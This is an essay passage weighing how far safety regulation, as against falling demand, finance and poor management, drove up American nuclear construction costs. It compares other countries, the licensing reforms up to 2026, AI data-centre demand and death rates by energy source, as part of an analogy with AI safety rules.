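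In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, made the most forceful case against the regulators. He distinguished the strictness of the rules from what he called "regulatory turbulence", the constant changing of rules for plants already under construction. He compared it to redesigning a house during construction, which costs far more than changing the plans before work starts.

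Cohen's labour figures come from a Department of Energy database. In 1987 dollars, labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at a plant with median costs and $660 at the plants with the best record, compared with $520 at a coal plant. The largest gap was in field supervision, on which the median plant spent nearly five times as much as the best. Cohen blamed regulatory turbulence for the difference. But the best plants had the same regulator, so the figures could equally be evidence of bad management at the others. They would support Cohen's explanation more clearly if the best plants had also faced fewer rule changes, and his table doesn't show whether they did.

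The engineer Jack Devanney makes a more radical argument in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, a book that reached many technology enthusiasts through a long summary by Crawford (2021), a writer on the history of progress. Devanney puts much of the blame on ALARA, the rule that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In his account, regulators considered a cost reasonable as long as nuclear power stayed roughly as expensive as its competitors, much the same principle that Aaronson ascribed to anti-nuclear activists. When oil and coal prices shot up in the 1970s, regulators could therefore demand much more, and utilities in a hurry to build agreed to almost anything. Devanney adds that coal later became cheap again, but the nuclear rules stayed the same.

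The Sequoyah plant was supposed to open in 1973 at a cost of $300 million, but it opened in 1981 at a cost of $1.7 billion. Consumer prices roughly doubled in between, so the real increase was nearer threefold than sixfold, which is still terrible. A plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 needed 1,267,000 by 1978, even though digital electronics should have been reducing the amount. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that cable use rose, from 2,000 feet per megawatt in a 1971 design to about 5,000 in plants due to open in the early 1980s.

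ALARA doesn't explain the whole cost increase very well, though. It concerns radiation doses, while much of the extra cable, the earthquake supports and the fire barriers came from accident-prevention rules that would have existed without ALARA. In 1975 the NRC also set a yardstick for the equipment that limits a plant's routine releases. It was $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (one rem of radiation to one person), regardless of the price of coal.

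Devanney's mechanism also should have stopped raising costs once nuclear power was about as expensive as coal. But Komanoff estimated in 1985 that electricity from the newest reactors would cost 70 to 80 percent more than electricity from new coal plants over their lifetimes. A weaker version of the argument, that nobody at the agency had any reason to care what a rule cost, is still consistent with this estimate. Devanney also partly blames the industry, particularly for treating quality control as filling in forms instead of testing the finished work.

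*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed accounting. It divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and calculates how much each contributed to the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision, temporary buildings, payroll taxes and other things that don't end up as part of the plant, made up 72 percent of the increase.

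Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. People who blame regulation often cite that figure, and Pielke connects it with changing requirements. Some of the money certainly went on complying with rules, but supervisors and engineers also cost more when a project is badly run. The database's compilers listed several causes, including new safety rules, owners' reactions to them, unfinished designs, rigid quality assurance and low morale. Nobody knows how much of the indirect increase was due to regulation.

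Eash-Gates and colleagues came closer to an answer for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They modelled its cost from the amounts and prices of steel and concrete, wages, and how fast crews put the materials in place. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but crews became about 40 percent slower with steel and 50 percent slower with concrete. They traced each change to a likely cause and attributed about 30 percent of the cost increase directly to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work.

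The 30 percent figure probably underestimates the total effect of safety rules, because engineers also redesigned the containment building partly for safety and the researchers counted that separately. The figure also applies only to the containment, whose direct cost is 3 or 4 percent of the plant's total. Still, it fits badly with the idea that regulation was the only thing that went wrong. A survey of workers at six plants also found that craftsmen were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and that missing materials and tools caused more than a quarter of the wasted time.

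### Demand, finance and management

Utilities ordered reactors in the early 1970s because they expected to need much more electricity. Demand had grown by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years, and most companies assumed it would keep growing at that rate. Then the oil embargo of 1973 brought higher energy prices and a recession. American electricity use did not grow at all in 1974, and from 1973 to 1982 it grew by only 2.6 percent a year. A utility that planned in 1972 for ten more years of the old growth was preparing to supply twice as much electricity, when at the new rate it would need only 29 percent more.

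Many utilities soon had more power plants than they needed. The reserve margin, the capacity a utility has beyond its highest expected demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982, even though utilities had cancelled or postponed many plants. Expensive reactors made the surplus somewhat worse, because utilities raised prices to cover the cost and customers then used less electricity. But the 1974 slump in demand came before most of those reactors had opened.

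The companies were also running out of money. In 1970 nearly 80 percent of electric utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings, and by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Their shares sold at an average of 70 percent of book value that year, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant reduced the value of the old ones. In its foreword to the 1984 report, the Office of Technology Assessment cites a reactor in Washington State that was 60 percent complete and had cost $2.1 billion when work stopped, perhaps for good.

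Price regulation did contribute to these financial troubles. State commissions set the price of electricity, and many would not let a utility charge customers for a plant until it was running. Eight states banned such early charges by law or referendum. OTA thought the way commissions set prices might discourage any plant that was expensive to build and cheap to run. This is a real criticism of government, but it doesn't support an argument against AI safety rules because it concerns how prices were set, not safety.

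Management made an enormous difference to cost. Shoreham, on Long Island, was on course to cost $3,500 per kilowatt in 1982 prices, while Duke Power was building its McGuire reactors in North Carolina for $840 under the same federal regulator. Higher wages and a shorter building season in the Northeast explained only part of the gap. NRRI (1980), a research institute for state utility regulators, had already reported that Shoreham would cost at least five times its first estimate.

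The EIA found that utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager. Costs also fell with experience only when the utility was the manager. Duke, for example, built its own plants. An able manager could comply with a new rule more cheaply than a poor manager, so the cost of a regulation depended partly on who had to comply with it.

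Komanoff now blames management even more than he used to. In September 2026 he announced that he supports building more reactors. *Beyond Vogtle*, a paper he wrote with James Boucher, calls Georgia Power a serial incompetent and argues that the company bungled both the first two Vogtle reactors in the 1980s and the two that opened recently. It predicts that future American reactors will cost about half as much as the recent pair.

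Utilities also ordered larger and larger reactors, hoping for economies of scale. A reactor 25 percent larger would have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But it took about 18 percent longer, and the EIA associated that delay with a 22 percent higher cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

The industry never settled on a standard plant. More than 60 utilities bought from four reactor manufacturers, and over ten engineering firms designed the rest of each plant, so engineers on most projects had to solve problems from the beginning. Costs rose even when plants shared a reactor design. Eash-Gates and colleagues found this for all four of the most common American designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Changing rules may be part of the reason, since two plants with the same reactor could face different requirements a few years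 apart.

### Orders and cancellations around Three Mile Island

Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for killing the American nuclear industry. Buyers had also cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, and they later cancelled or indefinitely postponed all of the few they had ordered since 1975.

The accident did make things worse for the projects that were not cancelled. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), as reported by Pielke, found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Part of that difference would have existed anyway, because costs were already rising steeply. The later group also contains the slowest projects by definition, since a reactor begun in 1970 would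 be in it only if it had been badly delayed.

The timing also makes it hard to argue that safety rules alone ended the boom. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came in 1971, and the number of regulatory guides was already growing quickly, yet utilities placed a record number of orders in 1973. They stopped after the oil embargo, when demand stopped growing and money became tight. A defender of the cause premise can answer that utilities didn't yet know what the rules would cost them. That is a fair point, since companies starting work in 1972–73 expected to pay less than a third of what they eventually paid. But it would explain why utilities didn't resume ordering after 1975 more than why they stopped.

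A rough comparison with coal plants suggests that weak demand was not the only reason utilities cancelled reactors, since it should have affected both about equally. Utilities cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled. In 1982 they still planned to finish about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to cancel much of the nuclear capacity.

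Reactors did worse than coal plants because their real cost had risen more than fivefold, compared with about threefold for coal plants, and because they took much longer to build. Coal plants still took about five years, so a company unsure how much electricity it would need in ten years would naturally prefer one.

Most likely, weak demand and lack of money ended the boom in orders, and high costs kept utilities from ordering again. Safety regulation was an important cause of the high costs, so the premise that regulation stopped reactor building is partly true. The premise is too strong if it means that the industry would have kept growing as planned under lighter rules, because the country in 1975 had little use for the hundreds of reactors planners had imagined.

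### Why nobody can give regulation's exact share

In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, published *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. The essay accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying, out of dislike for deregulation, that regulation affected costs. The institute had been less certain in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which presented its own cost data. There it mentioned dozens of probable causes and thought electricity demand and industry structure might matter as much as regulation.

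The effect of regulation on reactor costs is hard to separate from other causes because several things changed together during the 1970s. Rules multiplied, reactors grew, construction workers became less productive and inexperienced utilities entered the business. Regression can separate causes only if they sometimes vary independently, and these mostly didn't. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that a reactor that took 1 percent longer to build had a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost, but it could not determine how much of this was due to changing rules and how much to poor management. It said that separating them would require tracing each plant's history, change by change.

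Comparing similar reactors built years apart is the closest thing to an experiment on how new rules affected costs. Florida Power & Light finished St. Lucie 1 in 1976 and St. Lucie 2 in 1983, and intended the two to differ only in rule changes and some management improvements. The second cost about 50 percent more after inflation. Commonwealth Edison expected its Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than the similar reactors it had finished at Zion ten years earlier. Since better management should have made the later plants cheaper, these figures suggest that new rules could add half or more to the cost of a reactor, even for a competent builder. However, these are only two comparisons, and wages, suppliers and workers had also changed.

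The newest plants of the period are slight evidence that changing the rules did more damage than having strict ones. Reactors with construction permits from 1971 to 1974 took an average of 120 months from permit to operation. Those with permits from 1975 to 1977 were expected to take about 100 months, although the rules were no looser. Their builders knew about many of the requirements before they started and could design for them. OTA warned that the sample was small and that some of the later plants might still run late.

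A more recent case seems easier to measure because nobody had started building. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that a factory could make in modules. To get the NRC to certify the design, it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour and supplied millions of pages of information, according to *Nuclear Deregulation*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. A small company without a rich backer could hardly afford that. Certification covers only the design, so anyone who wants to build the plant still needs a licence for the site.

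Even this bill was only partly a cost of regulation, because NuScale would have had to do much of the engineering and testing anyway to sell anyone a working reactor. Its first project, for a group of towns and utilities in the western United States, also failed after the NRC had certified the original design. As steel and borrowing became more expensive, the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, an increase eight times what the company had spent on certification. Too few towns signed up for the electricity, and the partners cancelled the project in November 2023.

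The studies also measure what rules cost but not whether they were useful, which limits the evidence for both this premise and the next. Utilities recorded the cost of rerouting cables after the Browns Ferry fire in the same accounts as the cost of preparing for a pipe break that Devanney considers physically impossible. The steel supports that cost two or three times the normal price may have been a waste of money, or the paperwork may have exposed bad steel.

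It is sometimes unclear whether to attribute a cost to regulation or to mismanagement. The Zimmer plant in Ohio was nearly finished in November 1982 when the NRC ordered its owners to stop safety-related construction, because inspectors had found faulty work and unreliable quality records. Correcting the problems would have cost so much that the owners converted the plant to burn coal instead. The loss of the reactor can be attributed as much to its builders as to the regulators.

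## Other countries and later attempts to ease the rules

If safety rules made American reactors unaffordable, countries with different rules should have built them more cheaply, and several did, by a wide margin. American companies should also have started building again once the rules became easier. They have barely done so, though the rules were not the only thing keeping buyers away.

### Costs and build times abroad

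The economists Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) give average build times for six countries in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*. The table shows the build times for four of those countries beside their overnight costs per kilowatt. The French costs come from the same paper and are in 2010 euros, while the others come from Pielke and are in 2010 dollars.

| Country | Average build time | Cost of earlier reactors | Cost of later reactors |
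|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 years | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| France | 6.5 years | €920 (finished 1980) | €2,200 (finished 2000) |
| Japan | 4.1 years | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | 4.9 years | $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,760–2,060 (begun 2008–13) |

Build time runs from the start of construction to the first electricity, so it leaves out the years a company spends getting permission.

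South Korea is the only country in the table where reactors became cheaper. The cost fell for 25 years, to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, then rose a little when the country moved to a larger model. Japan built fastest, but its costs rose in the 1980s and then fluctuated without rising much further.

China started later and has done better still. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that China's cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed about level since. Reactors there usually take five or six years to build. Pielke, citing the same team, reports a steeper fall, from $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest units. The $1,300 figure looks too low, because the ten reactors approved in April 2025 should cost $27 billion together, according to Energy Connects' *China Approves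 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025). If each has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, that is roughly $2,500 per kilowatt, which is still less than a quarter of the overnight cost of the new reactors at Vogtle.

Wages and exchange rates distort comparisons like that one, and nobody has audited the Chinese figures. Lead author Shangwei Liu said in a talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, that they come from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and environmental filings. Liu then removed interest by assuming every builder had borrowed at 3.5 percent. The scale of construction is not in doubt, though. China has about 30 reactors under construction, nearly half the world's total, and Caixin's *China's Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 spending at 161 billion yuan, or $23.6 billion.

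France modelled its first series of reactors on Beaver Valley, a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the NRC, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report that Beaver Valley's first unit took six years from construction permit to operating licence, while the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen. The French 900-megawatt reactors took about five and a half years on average, including those finished in the mid-1980s, so the basic technology did not require thirteen years.

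### The argument over the data

For decades nobody outside the French state knew what its reactors had cost. Grubler (2009), an energy researcher in Austria, reconstructed the costs in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*. He had yearly spending totals but no figures for single reactors, so he assumed a pattern for how spending rises and falls during construction and used it to divide each year's total among the reactors being built. By his best estimate, the real cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5 times between the first reactors and the last four, which used a new French design, the N4.

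In 2012 France's national audit office published costs for pairs of reactors. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added engineering expenses that they got from EDF, the state electricity company, and their figures rise by a factor of about 2.4. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, by Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, concludes that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. The estimates differ partly because Grubler's totals include interest during construction.

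Costs at least doubled on either account. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that builders got better with practice on reactors of the same size and type. Liu reads the French record similarly, with costs staying about level within a design and jumping when EDF moved to a new one.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus started a wider dispute in 2016 by publishing costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, concluded that the United States was an outlier and that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) answered that costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country studied, except South Korea, whose figures came from the company that built the reactors. Koomey and his colleagues also objected to the use of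 overnight costs, which leave out the cost of delay, and to the inclusion of small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and 1960s. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that the critics had confused the trend in costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

The critics are right about the demonstration reactors. Japan's first one had a capacity of 10 megawatts and cost $12,400 per kilowatt, which is very weak evidence of whether reactors a hundred times larger get cheaper as builders gain experience. The critics are also right about interest, but including it would widen the gap between American and Korean costs, because a Korean reactor that took five years to build ran up much less interest than an American one that took ten.

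The two camps disagree less about the cause premise than their tone suggests. Both accept that costs rose in most places and that the American increase was extreme. Even the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, says France, Canada and West Germany went through something similar on a smaller scale. Reactors seem to have become more expensive in most of the West for reasons not specific to America, and then something in America made the increase there several times larger.

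### Standard designs, practice and state money

EDF ordered reactors in batches and tried to keep each batch identical. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled that when an engineer had a clever improvement, it would go on file for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". South Korea settled on a standard plant in 1984, and a single state-owned company built it repeatedly.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to measure how much repeated building lowers the cost of a reactor. Slow building raises costs, but a company can also spend more to finish sooner, so a simple comparison of cost and build time would mix the two effects. To separate them, they used forecasts of electricity demand, which give a utility a reason to hurry but don't directly change the price of the work. They concluded that the second reactor of a given model costs 12.4 percent less than the first if the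 same firm manages both projects, but their coefficient implies a saving nearer 8 percent each time experience doubles. Experience with other models or at other firms brought no measurable saving. This suggests that the American industry of the 1970s, which had dozens of firms and designs, had limited opportunity to lower costs through repetition.

Standard designs can't be the whole explanation, however. The same paper scores each country on how alike its reactors under construction were, with 1 meaning they were all the same model. Britain scored 0.86 and took 8.6 years per reactor, while Japan scored 0.34 and took 4.1. By the paper's estimates, the United States would have built its reactors in 14 to 22 percent less time if they had been as standardised as South Korea's, but South Korea took 47 percent less time than the United States.

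Liu attributes most of the fall in China's nuclear costs to domestic suppliers. Some Chinese-made components, such as cranes and pumps, cost half as much as imports, and plants with more domestic content were cheaper. Reactor size and builders' experience explained the fall much less well. But domestic content rose while Chinese builders were gaining experience and the government was settling on a few designs, so this analysis has the same weakness as the American regressions.

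State finance didn't directly lower overnight costs, but its low interest rates reduced the final bill. A $4 billion plant built over six years would leave its owner owing about $4.4 billion at the 3.5 percent that Chinese state companies pay, compared with $5.1 billion at 8 percent. State backing also kept orders coming. French electricity demand fell far short of the forecasts after the oil crisis, as American demand did, but EDF kept building until it had too many reactors and had borrowed nearly twice its annual revenue. It sold the surplus electricity abroad and encouraged people to heat their homes with it. An American utility with falling credit ratings couldn't have kept borrowing and building like this under any safety rules.

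France, South Korea and China are awkward examples for people who use nuclear power to argue for smaller government, because all three had state-owned builders, long-term industrial plans and officials who chose the technology.

### Laxer rules or steadier ones

Countries that built nuclear plants cheaply had steadier rules than the United States, but most of them also had weaker regulators, so the evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two very well.

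In France, the safety authorities belonged to the industry ministry or were controlled by the state's nuclear research agency. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently of the government and the industry, so French builders could expect stable rules. Costs rose anyway. Grubler attributes the increase mainly to EDF's desire for bigger reactors and officials' desire to replace the American design with a French one, and he thinks safety improvements played a small part. If he is right, a nuclear industry can more than double its own costs without an outside regulator forcing it to, and some of the American increase probably had similar causes.

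Regulation seems to explain part of the difference between America and France. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's main model, American reactors took about 31 percent longer to build after the Three Mile Island accident, with the model's other factors held constant, while the accident had no detectable effect on construction times in France. The estimate is only suggestive, because it also reflects anything else that changed in America after 1979, including the jump in interest rates.

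Experience in South Korea and Japan suggests that weak oversight has risks. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers in South Korea had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Operators had to shut down reactors to replace cables, and several plants under construction fell behind schedule. American quality paperwork is meant to prevent that kind of fraud, though it could double or triple the price of a steel support. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the industry had captured the regulator.

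China offers some evidence that strict design standards are affordable. After Fukushima, its government moved to newer designs with more safety features, including the American AP1000 and the French EPR. The first units were slow and expensive. The two EPRs at Taishan cost about 85 billion yuan instead of the planned 50 billion, and the first AP1000, at Sanmen, took nine years. Since 2019 China has ordered many more reactors of the newer generation, and Liu and colleagues still describe its costs as largely stable. Steady rules probably helped. But Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* points out that China's speed also depends on having no independent regulators, public participation or courts that can overrule an agency. An American reformer could copy the fixed designs without the rest, but nobody knows how much of the saving would remain.

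### The combined licence and the 2005 subsidies

The NRC created the combined licence in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in 1992. A company could pair it with a reactor design that the NRC had already certified. The reform addressed two of the industry's main complaints, but no company applied for a combined licence until 2007.

Easier licensing wasn't enough by itself to bring buyers back, but that doesn't prove the old process was harmless. In the 1990s the country had plenty of generating capacity, gas was cheap, and some states were opening their electricity markets to competition, which made a slow and expensive plant a worse investment.

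The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added federal loan guarantees and a tax credit for each unit of electricity from new reactors. It also promised to insure the first six reactors against delays caused by the NRC or by lawsuits, with up to $500 million each for the first two. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors. The NRC's budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff grew by about a third, to handle the work.

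Then the recession cut electricity demand, and fracking made gas very cheap. The NRC later granted combined licences for 14 reactors, but the owners began building only four and finished two. Construction never began on the other ten, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that permission was the main obstacle.

Supporters of the cause premise can reasonably reply that some reviews took so long that the market had changed before they ended. The NRC licensed two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida in 2018, almost nine years after the application. A licence in 2011 might have led to a plant, but judging by the four reactors whose owners did go ahead, it might also have led to a financial disaster.

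### Vogtle

Georgia Power and its partners applied in March 2008 to add two reactors to the two already running at Vogtle. They chose Westinghouse's AP1000, which the NRC had certified in 2006. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new reactors to withstand the crash of a large airliner, so Westinghouse had to strengthen the building around the reactor. The agency rejected Westinghouse's first attempt and approved a revised design at the end of 2011. In February 2012 it issued the licence, its first combined licence for construction.

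The owners expected to pay about $14 billion and to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 opened in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion. Excluding interest, the cost was about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 prices.

Pielke summarises the Department of Energy's explanation. Construction began before the engineers had finished the detailed design. The plan relied on large factory-built modules that were supposed to arrive ready to install, but they came late and incomplete. Between 40 and 80 percent of some components failed their tests, so crews had to redo the work. After thirty years without new projects, few of the workers had ever built a reactor.

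Westinghouse had promised to do much of the work at a fixed price, and in March 2017 it went bankrupt. It was also building two AP1000s at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, whose owners abandoned the project that July after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners kept building. They had federal loan guarantees that eventually reached $12 billion, and Georgia law let the power company charge customers for financing costs during construction, which many states had refused to allow in the 1970s.

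Regulation did contribute to the overrun. The airliner rule forced a late change to a design that the NRC had already certified, which the reformed process was meant to prevent. In 2012 the contractors and the owners went to court over about $900 million, much of it for the redesign and the wait for approval. Even if all of that was the regulator's fault, it was only about 4 percent of the eventual overrun. The claim doesn't cover later costs, such as the work that crews had to redo in 2021 after inspectors found cables for separate safety systems too close together. That rework can be seen as a cost of both regulation and bad workmanship.

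The combined licence protects a builder from rule changes by fixing the design at the start, but the builder then needs the NRC's approval for many of its own changes. In 2012 inspectors found that steel reinforcement in the foundation of Vogtle Unit 3 didn't match the licensed design, and the company had to have the licence amended before it could pour the concrete. Needing approval for changes would have been a minor problem if Vogtle's design had been finished, but it wasn't, and the owners needed well over a hundred amendments. Several companies now planning reactors have gone back to the old two-step process, which lets them settle the details while they build.

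Regulation is partly to blame for the inexperience too, to the extent that earlier rules caused the generation-long gap in construction. But France had a similar result after a shorter gap. In 2007 it began building a reactor at Flamanville, its first in well over a decade, with an estimate of a little over €3 billion. The reactor cost about €13 billion before interest and first supplied electricity in December 2024, seventeen years after work began. Inexperience also wasn't the only trouble with the AP1000, since Chinese crews who had been building reactors continuously still needed nine years for the first one.

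Vogtle's Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3 and was built more smoothly, under the same regulator and rules. This is evidence that a reactor project can go badly wrong for reasons that have little to do with licensing, but it doesn't show what Vogtle would have cost under the rules of 1967.

### The reforms of 2019 to 2026

In the mid-2010s, start-ups began designing smaller reactors, some cooled by molten salt, liquid sodium or gas instead of water. They complained that the NRC's rules were written for large water-cooled plants. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the agency to write licensing rules for any reactor technology. These rules, known as Part 53, specify how safe a reactor must be and give companies more freedom in how to achieve it.

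The NRC held more than 30 public meetings, rewrote its draft after companies objected that it wouldn't speed anything up, and published the final rule on 30 March 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had predicted in 2018 that such a rule would take several years and probably wouldn't make licensing faster. It did take several years, but it is too early to tell whether it will make licensing faster. Longstreth and colleagues report that early reviewers found significant improvements.

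Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to change the NRC's attitude and lower its fees. The act required the agency to add to its mission statement that it enables the use of nuclear power for the benefit of society, and to cut what it charges developers of advanced reactors for staff time. The new rate of $148 an hour is less than half the normal one.

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. In the order on the NRC, he accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans "from the most remote risks". The order made the cause and excess premises official policy. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and it gave the agency until November 2026 to rewrite its regulations. By July 2026 the NRC had finished or was working on more than 25 new rules, including its proposal to drop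 ALARA and the overhaul of licensing it proposed that month.

Under another part of the programme, the Department of Energy has been bypassing the NRC by authorising test reactors itself, aiming to have three running by July 2026. A company whose test reactor succeeds must still get an NRC licence before it can sell electricity commercially. Just Security warns that the department would be both promoting and regulating the same technology, as the AEC did.

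Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. New plants will take longer to appear. By March 2026 no new plant had followed Vogtle 4, and the extra capacity closest to completion was to come from reopening closed reactors or raising the output of working ones.

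Longstreth and colleagues favour further reform, including an end to compulsory hearings, but they think the government may be changing too much at once. An agency that is reorganising and rewriting all its rules has less time for applications, and companies have to learn the new procedures. They also worry about public confidence. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, warned that such actions could undermine public support for it.

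### AI companies as customers

The demand that disappeared in 1974 has come back, in large part because of AI companies, whose data centres need a great deal of power at all hours. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use as much electricity as Japan by 2030, according to Just Security.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of its output so that the owner would reopen it. Google and Amazon have invested in companies that design small reactors. Supplying power for AI is now one of the US government's main reasons for loosening nuclear rules, and one of the May 2025 orders provides for reactors to power AI data centres at federal sites.

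Customers like these solve a financing problem that licensing reform didn't address. A technology company with plenty of cash can sign a decades-long contract, which makes it easier for a builder to borrow, much as state backing did in France. Reopening an old reactor provides little evidence about the cause premise, though, because its owners paid for the construction decades ago. The Just Security article raises the concern that these customers are in a hurry. It also notes that Congress wrote the nuclear accident liability law with large utilities in mind, and that a technology company buying power from a reactor on its own land might fall outside the federal scheme.

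### Results that would count for or against the premise

The current reforms are a better test than those of 1992 and 2005 because demand has returned. If companies get licences within 18 months, have customers waiting, and still don't build, then the NRC's procedures weren't holding them back. The same follows if they build under lighter rules and run as far over budget as Vogtle did.

A building boom would be harder to interpret, because subsidies, rich customers and easier rules have all arrived together. Lower costs wouldn't settle the matter either, since the next AP1000s should be cheaper than Vogtle anyway, now that the design is finished and some people know how to build it. Even if the cost fell by half, Komanoff and Boucher's explanation, bad management at Vogtle, would account for the drop as well as the premise does.

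Better evidence would come from the builders' accounts. The premise would gain considerable support if the savings were mostly in engineering hours, inspections and rework, and could be traced to particular rules that the NRC had dropped. It would gain more if the cost of AP1000s fell faster in America than abroad, where the American reforms don't apply. These results are years away, since a large reactor begun in 2027 and built at the average French speed would open in 2033.

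## What nuclear caution cost and what it bought

The harm from not building a reactor comes from whatever generates the electricity instead, which for most of the past fifty years was usually coal. The analogy's second premise, that caution about nuclear power did more harm than it prevented, therefore depends on how many deaths the substitute caused and how many accidents the caution prevented. Researchers can estimate deaths from coal smoke reasonably well, but it is much harder to estimate the number of accidents prevented.

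### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a website that compiles research statistics, has estimated how many deaths each energy source causes per terawatt-hour through accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is about a year's electricity for 95,000 American homes.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
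| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

By these figures coal is about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power. Most of the people coal kills die of heart and lung disease after years of breathing fine particles. Hydropower would look nearly as safe as wind if a typhoon had not burst the Banqiao dam in China in 1975.

Nuclear power's death rate depends heavily on how many deaths are attributed to Chernobyl. Ritchie counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all resulted from the strain of evacuation. Some researchers expect Chernobyl's fallout to eventually cause as many as 60,000 cancer deaths. Using that estimate raises nuclear power's rate to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is still lower than the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

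The coal figure comes from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who studied European plants, and it is now out of date for some countries. Lucas Henneman and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, estimated that particles from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 people over 65 a year between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020. Deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power fell from about 22 to about two. Owners had fitted filters and scrubbers, largely because pollution rules required them, and had closed many of the dirtiest plants. Replacing American coal power with a reactor in 1985 would therefore have prevented many more deaths per unit of electricity than doing so today.

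### From lives saved to lives lost

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) used death rates like these to estimate how many lives nuclear power had saved. They assumed that all the electricity reactors produced between 1971 and 2009 would otherwise have come from fossil fuels, about 95 percent from coal and the rest from gas. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, reported in *Life-saving case for nuclear* that the saving was around 76,000 lives a year by the 2000s.

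The death rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Kharecha and Hansen applied European averages to the whole world, though some coal plants emit three times as much dangerous pollution as the average they used. Their upper estimate is that nuclear power prevented more than 7.5 million deaths.

Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers criticised the assumption that fossil fuels were the alternative to nuclear power. In *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied having presumed that nuclear power was the only major option for replacing fossil fuels. Their assumption seems fair for the years up to 2009, because wind and solar power were tiny and most countries had few good places left for dams. The assumption is harder to defend for the future. Dalton's *Nuclear Energy Has Prevented 1.8 Million Air Pollution Deaths, Says Report* (2013) gives their projection that nuclear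 power would prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million more deaths by mid-century. The low figure assumes that reactors replace gas and the high figure that they replace coal, but reactors that replaced solar panels would prevent hardly any deaths.

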